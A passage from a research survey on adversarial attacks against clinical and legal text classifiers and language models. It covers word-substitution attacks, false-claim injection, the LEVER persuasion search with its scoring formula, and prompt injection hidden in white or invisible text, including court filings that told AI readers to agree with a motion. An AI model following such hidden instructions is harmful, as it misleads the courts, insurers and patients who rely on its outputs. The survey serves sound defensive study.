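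The two altered excerpts that Raj and Devi print, both from Indian cases, raise doubts about whether the replacements preserve meaning. In the first, "failed to tell" became "faulted to tell". "Faulted" means "blamed", so the new phrase isn't correct English, although a careful reader could guess the intended meaning. The original sentence was already garbled and had lost its negation before the attack. It reads "He companyld number possibly have failed", apparently because an automatic clean-up had expanded "co" to "company" and replaced "not" with "number".

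In the second excerpt, "the statement of the appellant that accused" became "the statements of the appellant that accused No". A synonym swap shouldn't add a word, especially one that can negate a statement. Indian judgments refer to defendants as "accused No. 1" and "accused No. 2", so the two versions of the excerpt may just break off at different points. But if the attack did insert the "No", a lawyer would have to read the rest of the sentence before saying that the label was still correct.

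Another problem with Raj and Devi's printed algorithm, which keeps a replacement only if the label has flipped, is that it continues down the list after the first success. It keeps every additional replacement that leaves the label wrong and the similarity above 0.5. These extra edits don't help the attacker, and each one could change the facts. The software Raj and Devi built on normally stops as soon as the label flips, so their actual runs may have made fewer unnecessary edits than the printed algorithm would.

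### How many attacks survive a human check

Jin and colleagues found that human judges mostly rated TextFooler's altered texts as similar to the originals. A rating of "similar" scored 1 point, "ambiguous" half a point and "dissimilar" 0. The average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for pairs of sentences.

Morris and colleagues objected to asking people whether two sentences are similar, because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In a film review that described "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic"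 with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in half of TextFooler's texts.

They then used human ratings to set stricter limits. A substitute needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word, the altered text needed a similarity of at least 0.98 with the original text, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. The rest of TextFooler stayed the same. The table shows the share of attacks on BERT that succeeded.

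| Task | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Judges now agreed on average that the meaning was intact, with scores between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review collections. The limit on individual words had the largest effect. Without it, attack success rose to between 53 and 87 percent, depending on the task, while removing the sentence limit raised it to between 23 and 45 percent. Removing the grammar check made almost no difference. The importance of the word limit casts doubt on Raj and Devi's court results, because the only numerical limit they report is for whole texts.

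Morris and colleagues may have been stricter than an evasion attack requires, since an attack only has to preserve the document's correct label, not its exact meaning. Replacing "tedious" with "dreadful" changes the meaning of a film review, but the review is still negative. The new limits probably ruled out some attacks that kept the correct label and were therefore valid.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether altered reviews keep their original label by asking 378 people whether film and service reviews were positive or negative. The participants gave the original label to 88.8 percent of the unaltered reviews and 71.9 percent of the altered ones. Results varied widely across the nine attacks. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9 percent, not significantly below that for unaltered text. BAE and CLARE, which both take their substitutes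 from masked language models, came out at 55.4 percent, barely better than guessing between two labels. BERTAttack, the third attack of this type, reached 71.1 percent.

TextFooler often changes the meaning of a review without changing whether it is positive, but the label may not survive as well in other kinds of text. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people agreed with the original label on only 71.5 percent of TextFooler's altered question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Poor synonyms caused most of the problems, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". Clinical and legal writing contains many fixed phrases like this one.

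In Mondal's study, the attacks ranked in a different order on medical text than they had on reviews. Two biomedical experts labelled 100 altered texts from each attack on each collection. On the medical sentences, their labels matched the original for 78 percent of TextFooler's examples, 84 percent of BAE's and 90 percent of BBAEG's. On the tweets, the figures were 85, 88 and 94 percent. BAE did better than TextFooler here, possibly because a replacement word that reverses an opinion changes the meaning of a review but leaves the mention of a side effect in place.

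*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" success rate that takes human judgment into account. A rough version multiplies the ordinary rate by the share of successes that people accept. On the medical sentences, BBAEG lowered BERT's accuracy by 31 points, or 28 after counting only the nine tenths of successes that people accept. TextFooler lowered it by 26 points, or about 20 after the same correction. Even the corrected figures show a serious loss of accuracy in side-effect classifiers.

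No such figure exists for the court cases, so any correction is guesswork. Under the stricter limits, TextFooler kept 6 to 16 percent of its successes on the five general tasks. If the same proportion held for the court cases, BERT would lose roughly 3 to 8 points on the European cases instead of 48. The true loss could well be larger, because the attack can try many more words in a long judgment and because some changes of meaning don't affect the ruling. It could fall anywhere between roughly 3 and 48 points.

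### Whether a reader would suspect anything

Readers can notice that a document has been altered even when its label is still valid. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues recognised 60 percent of the altered reviews as the work of a computer. In the test by Morris and colleagues, judges told real sentences from TextFooler's with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the stricter limits, their accuracy fell to 59 percent.

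How suspicious a text looks depends heavily on the particular words. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) reprints some of the votes from that test, which had ten judges per sentence. One attack changed five words of a review, so that "paper thin supporting characters" became "paper lean favours qualities", and seven judges thought a computer had altered it. Another attack replaced only "special" with "singular" at the end of a long sentence, and one judge was suspicious, the same number as for the original.

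Tonni and colleagues collected graded ratings for four attacks and trained a model to predict how suspicious a sentence looks. They also showed that an attack can use these predictions to choose less suspicious changes. This helps an attacker who needs to get past a human reader, but a sentence can look natural and still be false, as "Patient reports chest pain" would if the patient had reported none.

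### Who confirmed the labels

Of the three clinical and legal studies in this section, only Mondal's had professionals label the altered texts. Chen and colleagues had experts approve types of change in advance. This is a useful but weaker check, because some types were safe only "in most circumstances" and they don't report checking individual cases. Raj and Devi report no check by a lawyer.

Mondal does not report how often the experts agreed with the original labels on unaltered texts, so some of the 10 percent that BBAEG appears to have spoiled may have been doubtful from the start. Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing in unaltered reviews. Such a comparison would matter even more for court cases, because lawyers who read only the facts will often disagree with the court's decision. A fair test would show the original facts to one group of lawyers and the altered facts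 to another, then compare how often each group predicts the actual ruling.

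## Reworded records and outside comments given to large language models

Most of the attacks so far targeted models trained on labelled examples of a single task. A large language model gets its task from an instruction in ordinary language and has been trained on far more text, including many typos and paraphrases. Its output should therefore depend less on the spelling or choice of a single word. But arguments and claims in its input can also change its output, which gives an attacker new ways to influence it.

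Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support this, but their readers can easily confuse rewording with adding false claims. Faithful rewording keeps the facts, so the correct label stays the same. Adding a false claim can change the correct label, depending on the task. If a coding model must list the conditions that a note documents, and someone adds an invented case of pneumonia to the note, the pneumonia code is correct and the fault lies with whoever added the case. But if a model must judge whether a tweet supports vaccination, a false claim placed beside the tweet doesn't change its author's view, so the correct label stays the same.

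Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exam questions, which only partly resemble document classification. As in classification, the model reads a text and picks one of a few options, so researchers can count changed answers. But the options differ from question to question, the answer usually requires knowledge that the text doesn't contain, and the options can give the answer away. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, removed the questions from a set of legal exam items and left only the four options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when it saw the questions. Editing a question has less effect if the model can often answer without it, so these tests may overstate how robust a model would be on real documents.

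### Noise and substituted words in legal tests

Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, inserted random characters into questions from real law exams. They used 500 multiple-choice and 400 open questions in each of two languages, English and German. A May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 74 percent of the English multiple-choice questions correctly with or without the added characters, but its accuracy in German fell by 4 points from 51 percent. On the open questions, which another Gemini model graded from 1 to 5, the average English score fell by 0.12 from 4.14 and the German score by 0.43 from 3.62.

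Ioannou and colleagues added heavy noise but describe the amount inconsistently, as 30 percent of tokens in one passage and 30 percent of character positions in another. By either description, they altered far more of the text than Raja and Tuwani did in the discharge summaries, where random typos in 2 percent of the tokens lowered an older billing-code model's precision by about 9 percent. This supports the idea that large language models tolerate typing noise better than older models, at least in English. However, the tasks are very different, and nobody chose the inserted characters for their effect on the model.

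A second test used BERT to substitute 15 percent of the tokens. Ioannou and colleagues report that both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on the law exams, and they conclude that word substitution harms these models more than character noise. In a general reading test with simple questions about an English passage, Gemini 1.5 Flash's average score fell from 4.94 to 3.88 out of 5 when 30 percent of the tokens were substituted.

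This is weak evidence about synonyms, because BERT's substitutes often change the meaning, and Ioannou and colleagues report no check that the correct answers were still correct afterward. In another general test, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After the substitutions, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose "neither" for most pairs in nearly every language. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as a safe fallback, but it may often have been the right answer. For example, "The judges rejected the appeal" follows from "The court dismissed the appeal", but not if BERT changes "appeal" to "proposal" in the second sentence. Random extra characters rarely change a sentence's meaning like this, so the two tests don't show that synonyms are more harmful than typos.

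The wording of the instruction had a large effect in a document classification task. Ioannou and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash sort clauses from online terms of service, 300 per language, into "clearly fair", "potentially unfair" and "clearly unfair". With a basic instruction, its accuracy was 44 percent in English, 45 in German, 43 in Italian and 52 in Polish. They then told it to judge only the legal effect on consumers and not to hesitate to choose a strong label if a clause created a significant imbalance. Accuracy on the same clauses rose to 66, 63, 61 and 65 percent, respectively.

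An outsider can't usually edit the instruction, but a party that runs its own disclosure software could add a phrase that makes the model less likely to label an email relevant. This would belong in the same category as the training and design choices that Guha and colleagues describe.

### Rewording medical questions

Clinicians describe the same patient in different ways, and a medical model should give the same answer each time. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions with five models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the BERT-type models BioBERT and ClinicalBERT. Alkaeed concludes that models mostly tolerate synonyms and simple paraphrases but often fail when sentence order or structure changes.

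One of his examples concerns a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. A model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) for the original question, but switched to fluid in the lungs when the sentences were reordered. When only the vocabulary changed, the diagnosis was still correct, but the model put it in a field called "My answer is" instead of the required "answer", so a classification system that reads the "answer" field would miss it. In the law exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash also departed from the required format often enough that Ioannou and colleagues had to extract some of its answers by hand.

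The study's check on meaning is weak, because the program picks synonyms by the similarity of their word vectors. One of Alkaeed's example pairs replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", so some of the reworded questions may have made little sense. The models are also several years old.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked the rewordings much more carefully. They produced ten candidate rewordings for each of 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections. A separate model then tested whether the original and the rewording each implied the other. This test can catch a swap such as "denies" for "reports", which a similarity score may miss. A language model reviewed the rewordings that passed, and a clinician audited the result.

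A comparison of 16 open models, some general and some with medical training, within the same families and sizes found that medical training had no consistent effect on stability. Several medical models were among the most stable, but strong general models were competitive. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answer, so confidence was a poor warning sign. This matters for any system that sends a document to a person only when the model is unsure, such as confidence-based sorting of pathology reports.

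Alkaeed and colleagues also measure how unstable a model is in the worst case, which matters more for an attack than the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that each faithful rewording has an independent 3 percent chance of changing the answer. The model looks stable on average, but an attacker who can try ten rewordings has about a 26 percent chance that at least one works, because $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$. The billing-code experiment showed the same gap between random typos and chosen ones.

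### Lay wording compared with false claims

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) compared the effects of rewording and of adding false information on the same items. The study tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, on three tasks of 100 items each.

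For the rewording, a program replaced medical terms with everyday equivalents from a published vocabulary. For the falsehood, Zhao and Yang used shared words to match each item with a health claim that fact-checkers had found unsupported, then put the claim in front of the prompt. They added a note warning the models that the evidence did not support the claim.

According to the paper's text, false claims lowered the open models' accuracy by an average of 6.8 points and lay wording lowered it by 1.8, though the figures in its table average 6.9 and 1.9. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy dropped 8 points with the false claims and did not drop with the lay wording.

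| Task | Possible answers | Change with false claim | Change with lay wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of tweets on COVID-19 vaccines | Favour, against, neutral | −12.3 points | −0.5 points |
| Questions about biomedical research | Yes, no, maybe | −5.8 points | −1.5 points |
| US medical licensing questions | Four different options each time | −3.5 points | −2.3 points |

Of the three tasks, sorting the tweets is the closest to document classification, and the false claims did by far the most damage there. One tweet expressed hope that a vaccine would work better than expected. All four models had correctly labelled it as favourable, but they all changed the label when the prompt began with the claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from vaccines. These changes were errors because the claim was not part of the tweet.

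The results on tweets may also understate the harm of lay wording, because people tend to tweet in everyday language and the program may have found little to replace. The exam questions contain many more medical terms, and there lay wording did nearly two thirds as much damage as the false claims. Each task has only 100 items, so a change of two points means two answers, and the smaller differences are unreliable. In Zhao and Yang's table, the confidence intervals before and after the false claims overlap for every model except Mistral, although they write that the intervals don't overlap.

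The drop in accuracy also understates how often the models changed their answers. When given the false claims, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 each changed nearly 20 percent of their answers, but their accuracy fell by only 8 and 6 points, respectively, because some answers changed from one wrong label to another or from wrong to right.

### Fabricated claims in hospital notes and altered laws

Where a false claim appears may affect whether a language model accepts it. In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, language models accepted fabricated medical claims in about 32 percent of cases. The rate was nearly 47 percent for claims in hospital notes and 9 percent for those in Reddit posts. Accounts of the study differ on whether it covered nine models or 20.

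The large gap between notes and posts fits the idea that models are more likely to accept text that sounds clinical, but it could also arise if the claims in the posts were easier to recognise as false. Accepting a false claim is also different from assigning a wrong label. A billing-code model has to rely on the note for most facts, since it can't examine the patient. If a provider invents a diagnosis and the insurer's model accepts it, the provider is upcoding. The result is more worrying where a model has to judge whether the note is plausible, for example when an insurer uses it to look for fraud.

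In law, Molfetta and colleagues tested how models respond to a false version of the law. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, such as by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Each model answered without documents, then with the two real acts, and then with altered versions. The alterations changed dates, jurisdictions, exceptions or the relationship between provisions, or added distracting material, but did not state the wrong answer outright. The instructions allowed the model to disregard context that seemed misleading. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test with medical licensing questions and background passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models.

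| Model | Law, no documents | Law, true documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, no passage | Medicine, true passage | Medicine, altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

Gemini's 14.0 percent is well below the 25 percent it would get by guessing, so the altered acts must have led it to particular wrong answers. It had answered 70.5 percent correctly without any documents, which means the false text often replaced a correct answer it could give on its own. Altering only a fifth of the text lowered the score of GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, from 88.4 percent with the true acts to 35.7 percent.

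These losses are large, but they come from false statements added to the text, and a document classifier would often be right to follow the altered version. If a regulation gives March as its effective date, a model that sorts regulations by date should use March, even if the real date was May. The experiment's answer key, however, follows the true law, so the test measures whether a model detects a false source. This matters most for legal software that looks up statutes before answering.

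Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily misled and that legal answers are more fragile than medical ones, but both conclusions need qualification. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the altered laws, but it also gained less than the larger models from the true ones, so it may make less use of documents. Four of the seven models, including Llama, scored lower with altered medical passages than with altered laws.

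### LEVER: outside comments that add no facts

The cleanest way to test persuasion is to leave the record unchanged and add only arguments. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) does this with an attack called LEVER. Its main target is Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" from TypeSafe. Jev reads a case and a question and returns a probability of yes, one of several named options, or a score on a scale. It writes no free text, so it can't make the format errors of ordinary chat models. Direct instructions placed in its input also rarely work. In practice, Jev is a document classifier that receives its list of labels with each question.

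Wang and colleagues first define what counts as manipulation. The question fixes a rule $R$ and the record supplies the facts $F$, so the correct decision is

$$D^* = R(F).$$

Some sources, such as a designated reviewer, have authority to change the facts. A decision can legitimately change only when such a source changes the facts, and any other change in the decision is manipulation. If an outsider's comment adds no fact, $F$, $R$ and $D^*$ stay the same, so a model that was right before the comment and changes its decision afterwards must now be wrong.

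The attacker may add up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each, and the application labels every one of them as external. The attacker knows the correct decision, can query the model up to 100 times per case, and sees its probabilities or scores. LEVER then works as follows:

1. Query the model on the unaltered record.
2. Choose a starting point, which is either the bare record or the record with comments from earlier rounds, and choose one of four ways of arguing.
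3. Have a language model, the writer, draft four comments that argue in that way.
4. Have a checker discard any comment that adds a fact, contradicts the record, rewrites the question, tells the model what to answer or claims authority. The checker is the same language model with a different prompt, and it doesn't know the correct decision.
5. Add each remaining comment to the text separately, query the target and record how far its answer moved.
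6. Repeat from step 2 until the decision flips by a clear margin or the budget runs out. After a flip, remove every comment that the flip doesn't need.

The four ways of arguing come from argumentation theory, which studies how one argument can attack another. The table illustrates them with invented comments on a hypothetical record, which describes a patient with knee pain who climbs stairs slowly and whose doctor has requested physiotherapy. The question is whether the treatment is medically necessary, and the correct answer is yes.

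| Way of arguing | What the comment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reinterprets a fact in the record | "Climbing stairs, even slowly, is a sign of good mobility." |
| Inference | Adds a condition or a reasoning step | "Treatment is necessary only if a patient can't manage daily life without it." |
| Criterion | Proposes another reading of the test in the question | "In ordinary usage, 'necessary' means much more than 'helpful'." |
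| Alternative | Presents a wrong answer as better supported | "'Not necessary' is the more natural description of someone who can manage stairs." |

In step 2, LEVER calculates a value for each combination of starting point and way of arguing, and picks the combination with the highest:

$$S = p - \lambda r + g + c\sqrt{\ln(N+1)/(n+1)}.$$

$p$ measures how close the model is to a wrong decision at that starting point. For a choice between options, it is the probability of the best wrong option minus that of the correct one, so it becomes positive when the decision flips. LEVER rescales scores to make them comparable with probabilities. The second term lowers the value of a starting point that LEVER has already used $r$ times. The term $g$ is the average progress a way of arguing has brought so far. The last term favours ways of arguing that LEVER has rarely tried, where $n$ is the number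 of tries and $N$ the total for all four. Wang and colleagues set the weights $\lambda$ and $c$ to 0.05 and 0.5. Unlike the greedy attacks on single words, this search can return to an earlier set of comments if a later one brings no progress.

### How often the comments worked

Wang and colleagues used 100 items from each of three general benchmarks, none of which contains clinical or legal documents. They attacked only the 216 items that Jev had answered correctly. A stronger language model that was not used in the attack then checked every successful attack for added facts and other violations.

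| Benchmark | Task | Correct before attack | Flipped | Flipped and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 91 | 20 (22.0%) | 16 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about a long story, with options | 67 | 44 (65.7%) | 40 |
| SST-5 | Rating a film review on five levels | 58 | 11 (19.0%) | 9 |
| All | | 216 | 75 (34.7%) | 65 (30.1%) |

A successful attack took 14.3 queries on average. Random variation doesn't explain the flips, because asking Jev the same question again without comments changed only 1.4 percent of its answers, and 72 of the 75 successful attacks worked again in all five repetitions. The arguments also mattered. A single note in which an observer named a wrong answer flipped half of the MuSR items but none of the BoolQ ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced the four ways of arguing with a general request for persuasive remarks, flips on a subset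 of 59 items fell from 21 to 5.

An earlier attack on Jev, called JevOut, shows why the ban on new facts matters. JevOut flipped 56.6 percent of the correct decisions, compared with 34.7 percent for LEVER. But 99 of JevOut's 125 successes added facts to the record, so the new decision may well have been right for the new text. Only 24 of the 125 passed the same check.

LEVER also flipped 47 to 67 percent of the correct decisions of five other models, compared with 15 to 31 percent for Jev on the same items. The five other models were all small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, and the comparison used at most 30 items per benchmark for each model. The writer was also fairly small, with 12 billion parameters. With a stronger writer, the share of attacked items that LEVER flipped using only comments that passed the check rose from 34 to 58 percent on the subset, so a well-equipped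 attacker could probably do better than the main results suggest.

### Whether every flip is an error

The claim that every flip is an error rests first on the assumption that the comments add no facts, which is well supported. The independent check rejected 10 of the 75 successes, so 30.1 percent is a safer estimate of the success rate than 34.7 percent. Two graduate students also examined 30 random successes without knowing which attack had produced them, and there was no case in which both found a new fact.

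It is less certain that the correct decision stayed the same. Wang and colleagues asked the two students this question directly, and their agreement was only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then told them to answer "yes" only if the text supplied a decisive new fact, which nearly builds the desired conclusion into the question, but agreement still reached only 0.14. This measure can be low even when two people mostly agree, if almost all their answers are the same, so the students' answers neither confirm nor refute the claim.

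The argument also assumes that the question fully specifies the rule, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that it rarely does. In the physiotherapy example, the insurer's policy may not define whether "necessary" means "helpful" or "indispensable". Both readings are then defensible, and the answer "not necessary", based on the comment about ordinary usage, may be debatable instead of wrong. If the policy does define the term, the same comment causes the model to make a clear error.

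Comments of this kind were the most effective in the experiment. Of the flips that needed only one comment, 62 percent used the criterion. Wang and colleagues accept that some readers will regard this as editing the question. On a subset of 58 correct decisions, LEVER still flipped 15, roughly a quarter, when it could not use the criterion, compared with 20 when it could use all four ways of arguing.

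Errors on the film reviews are the most doubtful. Before any attack, Jev's rating matched the official one on only 58 of 100 reviews, which suggests that neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. In one case, two comments described the sarcastic phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys" as praise, and Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral. Most readers would probably agree with the original rating, but this is a matter of judgement. Errors on the yes-or-no questions are easier to establish because the passage normally contains the answer.

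Lawyers might object to the definition of manipulation. Wang and colleagues rely on a result from game theory that a rational listener ignores unverifiable messages from someone with opposed interests. But a legal argument can be checked against the record and the law, and a judge who ignored counsel because they offered no new facts would miss good points. Under this definition, an outside comment that correctly points out a model's mistake is also manipulation. This doesn't affect the count of 75, because the attack started only from decisions that matched the answer key, but outside the experiment a manipulated decision may be correct. The researchers' own defence, the Provenance Gate, asks the model again without the outside comments, so it would block helpful comments too.

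### What this could mean for records and case files

No one appears to have tested LEVER on clinical or legal documents, but such documents contain arguments from interested parties. Providers write to insurers to argue that a treatment is necessary, and parties to a case write summaries that favour their own reading of the facts. An email sought in disclosure could include a remark such as "this thread is only about scheduling". These texts are rarely labelled as outside comments, so a model might give them more weight than Jev gave to LEVER's comments.

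The benchmark results suggest that broad judgments are more vulnerable than narrow ones. Jev changed 66 percent of its correct answers about the long stories, but only 22 percent of its correct answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. By analogy, "Is this treatment medically necessary?" and "Is this email privileged?" should be more open to argument than "Does this report mention a fracture?" This is a guess based on three general datasets, though it fits Wang and colleagues' observation that their attack works best on questions that leave the most unstated.

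LEVER requires access to probabilities or scores and involves testing about 14 versions of a case, which would be easier for a party running its own disclosure software than for a billing office. But an insurer's model might also receive persuasive text written without such testing, because providers have written letters of medical necessity for human reviewers for years and already know which arguments tend to succeed.

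## Instructions hidden in documents

The comments in the LEVER experiment only contained arguments for an answer. An attacker can also put instructions for the model in a document and hide them from human readers. This is prompt injection, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) traces the use of hidden instructions to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that invisible text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants then hid instructions in white text in their résumés, and some scientists did the same in their manuscripts. The practice reached the courts in 2026.

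### The page and the extracted text

A PDF stores a typed page largely as commands that draw characters at a given position, in a given font, size and colour. Software that extracts the text collects the characters but usually ignores their colour. A person therefore can't see white text on a white page, but a language model given the extracted text receives ordinary words with no sign that they were white.

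Optical character recognition extracts text from the image of a scanned page, so it cannot recover white type that is invisible on the printed page. A model can therefore receive different text from a digital filing and a scan of its printed copy.

In *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, Smith (2026) lists white type, tiny fonts, document metadata, images and invisible Unicode characters as ways to hide instructions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* gives a similar list for medical inputs. The table shows roughly what to expect from each method.

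| Hiding place | What a person sees | Text extracted from the file | Text from a scan of the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| White type | Blank space | Complete | Nothing |
| Tiny dark type | A thin line or specks | Complete | Usually garbled |
| Light grey type | Faint text, easy to miss | Complete | Possibly complete |
| Invisible characters | Nothing | Present unless the software removes them | Nothing |
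| Metadata | Nothing on the page | Present only if the software reads metadata | Nothing |
| Faint words in an image | Little or nothing | Nothing, but a model that reads images may pick them up | Possibly some |

Because a clinical note stored as plain text has no colours or fonts, an attacker can only hide an instruction with invisible characters or leave it visible and hope that nobody reads it. PDF letters, court filings and emails offer more places to hide instructions.

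### Why a conventional classifier has nothing to obey

A conventional classifier's task is fixed in its weights, and the document $x$ is its only input. A large language model computes something closer to

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; p(k \mid s, x),$$

where $s$ is the user's instruction. Because $s$ and $x$ share one stream of tokens, nothing strictly prevents the model from following an instruction that comes from $x$. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which studies instructions planted in files that investigators examine, contrasts this with databases. A database query can keep the command and the data separate by construction, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, and safeguards only make it less likely that a model will confuse the two.

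The invented email classifier from the first section gives weights to only three words: "JVT", "patent" and "unsubscribe". Adding a hidden instruction to mark the email as not relevant doesn't change the score, because the instruction contains none of these words. In a classifier with a larger vocabulary, its words would shift the score like any others, perhaps in the wrong direction.

Hidden text can still mislead a conventional classifier if it contains the right words. Adding "unsubscribe" twice in white text would lower the email's score exactly as much as adding it twice in black. White text would also hide "breast breast breast" at the end of a pathology report.

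Some models fall between the two types. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested models that receive a question or a list of options together with the text. One of them, GLiNER2.5-Decide, has 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Small changes to the text misled it in only 11.4 percent of cases, the lowest rate in the comparison, but added instructions produced the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3 percent. Because the model matches texts to named options, it may have responded to the name of the attacker's answer, which the instruction has to include, rather than to the instruction itself.

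### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In late July 2026, he filed a motion for default and used white text at the top and bottom to tell any AI model that read it to agree with the filing. He also wanted the model to reverse the denial of an earlier motion, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

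Unexplained white space on the page revealed the hidden text. Judge Walter Spader Jr. ordered Elliott to explain himself. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that Elliott hid more messages in his next filings, including a link to a SpongeBob scene, and told the news site 404 Media that it had all been an "audit" of the court's systems.

In his decision of 6 August, Spader described the text as "invisible to a human reader while remaining fully legible to any software" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on the case. Spader sanctioned Elliott anyway. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote, adding that the other side's lawyers might use AI even if the court did not. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision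 to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court (2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*).

The sanction was mild. Elliott may continue his case but must file on paper, in person. This fits the offence because white text does not show up in print. Elliott objected that the court's scans could still pick up light grey text, and he is probably right.

Press reports differ on details that do not affect the outcome. Koebler gives the font size as 3 points, while an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq gives 4. Jones Walker dates the motion to 24 July and Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* to 26 July.

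### Parauapebas

The Brazilian case came first, and the court in that case did use AI. Marques's *Prompt injection* describes Galileu as a generative system that helps judges and staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, a regional labour court developed Galileu, and the national council for the labour courts then adopted it for wider use.

Two lawyers in a labour claim hid a sentence in their petition asking any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the attached documents. Galileu flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed the document. In May 2026, the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined the lawyers 10 percent of the amount in dispute and referred them to the bar. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, gives that amount as R$842,500.87, which makes the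 fine about R$84,000, or US$16,000. He dates the judgment to 12 May, but Alcântara (2026), in *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais*, dates it to 13 May.

Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the lawyers may have aimed the sentence at software used to draft the defendant's reply rather than at the court. According to Lerer, the defendant never replied.

Other Brazilian courts have since responded. In July 2026, the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, a state court, endorsed the view that hidden prompts are a form of bad-faith litigation and adopted a security protocol against them (*Nota Técnica 24/2026*).

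### Would the Connecticut text have worked?

The hidden text failed in Connecticut because no model read it, and in Parauapebas because a filter stopped it first, so neither case reveals much about language models. 404 Media therefore uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the journalists asked about the hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, but that they were a reason to doubt the filer's good faith.

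This is mildly reassuring, but it was one trial of one chatbot. ChatGPT discussed noticing the hidden text only after a question mentioned it, so its answer is poor evidence of what had influenced the ruling. No run on the motion without the hidden text was reported either. If ChatGPT would have rejected a clean copy too, the trial shows only that the instruction was too weak to get a bad motion granted.

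Comparing against a clean copy is just as important when an injection appears to work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden request for a positive review that had been found in real scientific manuscripts. GPT-4o wrote positive reviews of the manuscripts with or without the request, and it did not follow a second request to leave out any negative points.

### Discharge letters and medical guidance

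*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant clinical experiment. It tested Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 50 real discharge letters, with and without planted instructions. One attack aimed to make the model recommend nifedipine, a drug for high blood pressure. The model never recommended the drug for the clean letters, but with the instruction added it did so for 35 of the 50 letters in one version of the attack and for all 50 in another.

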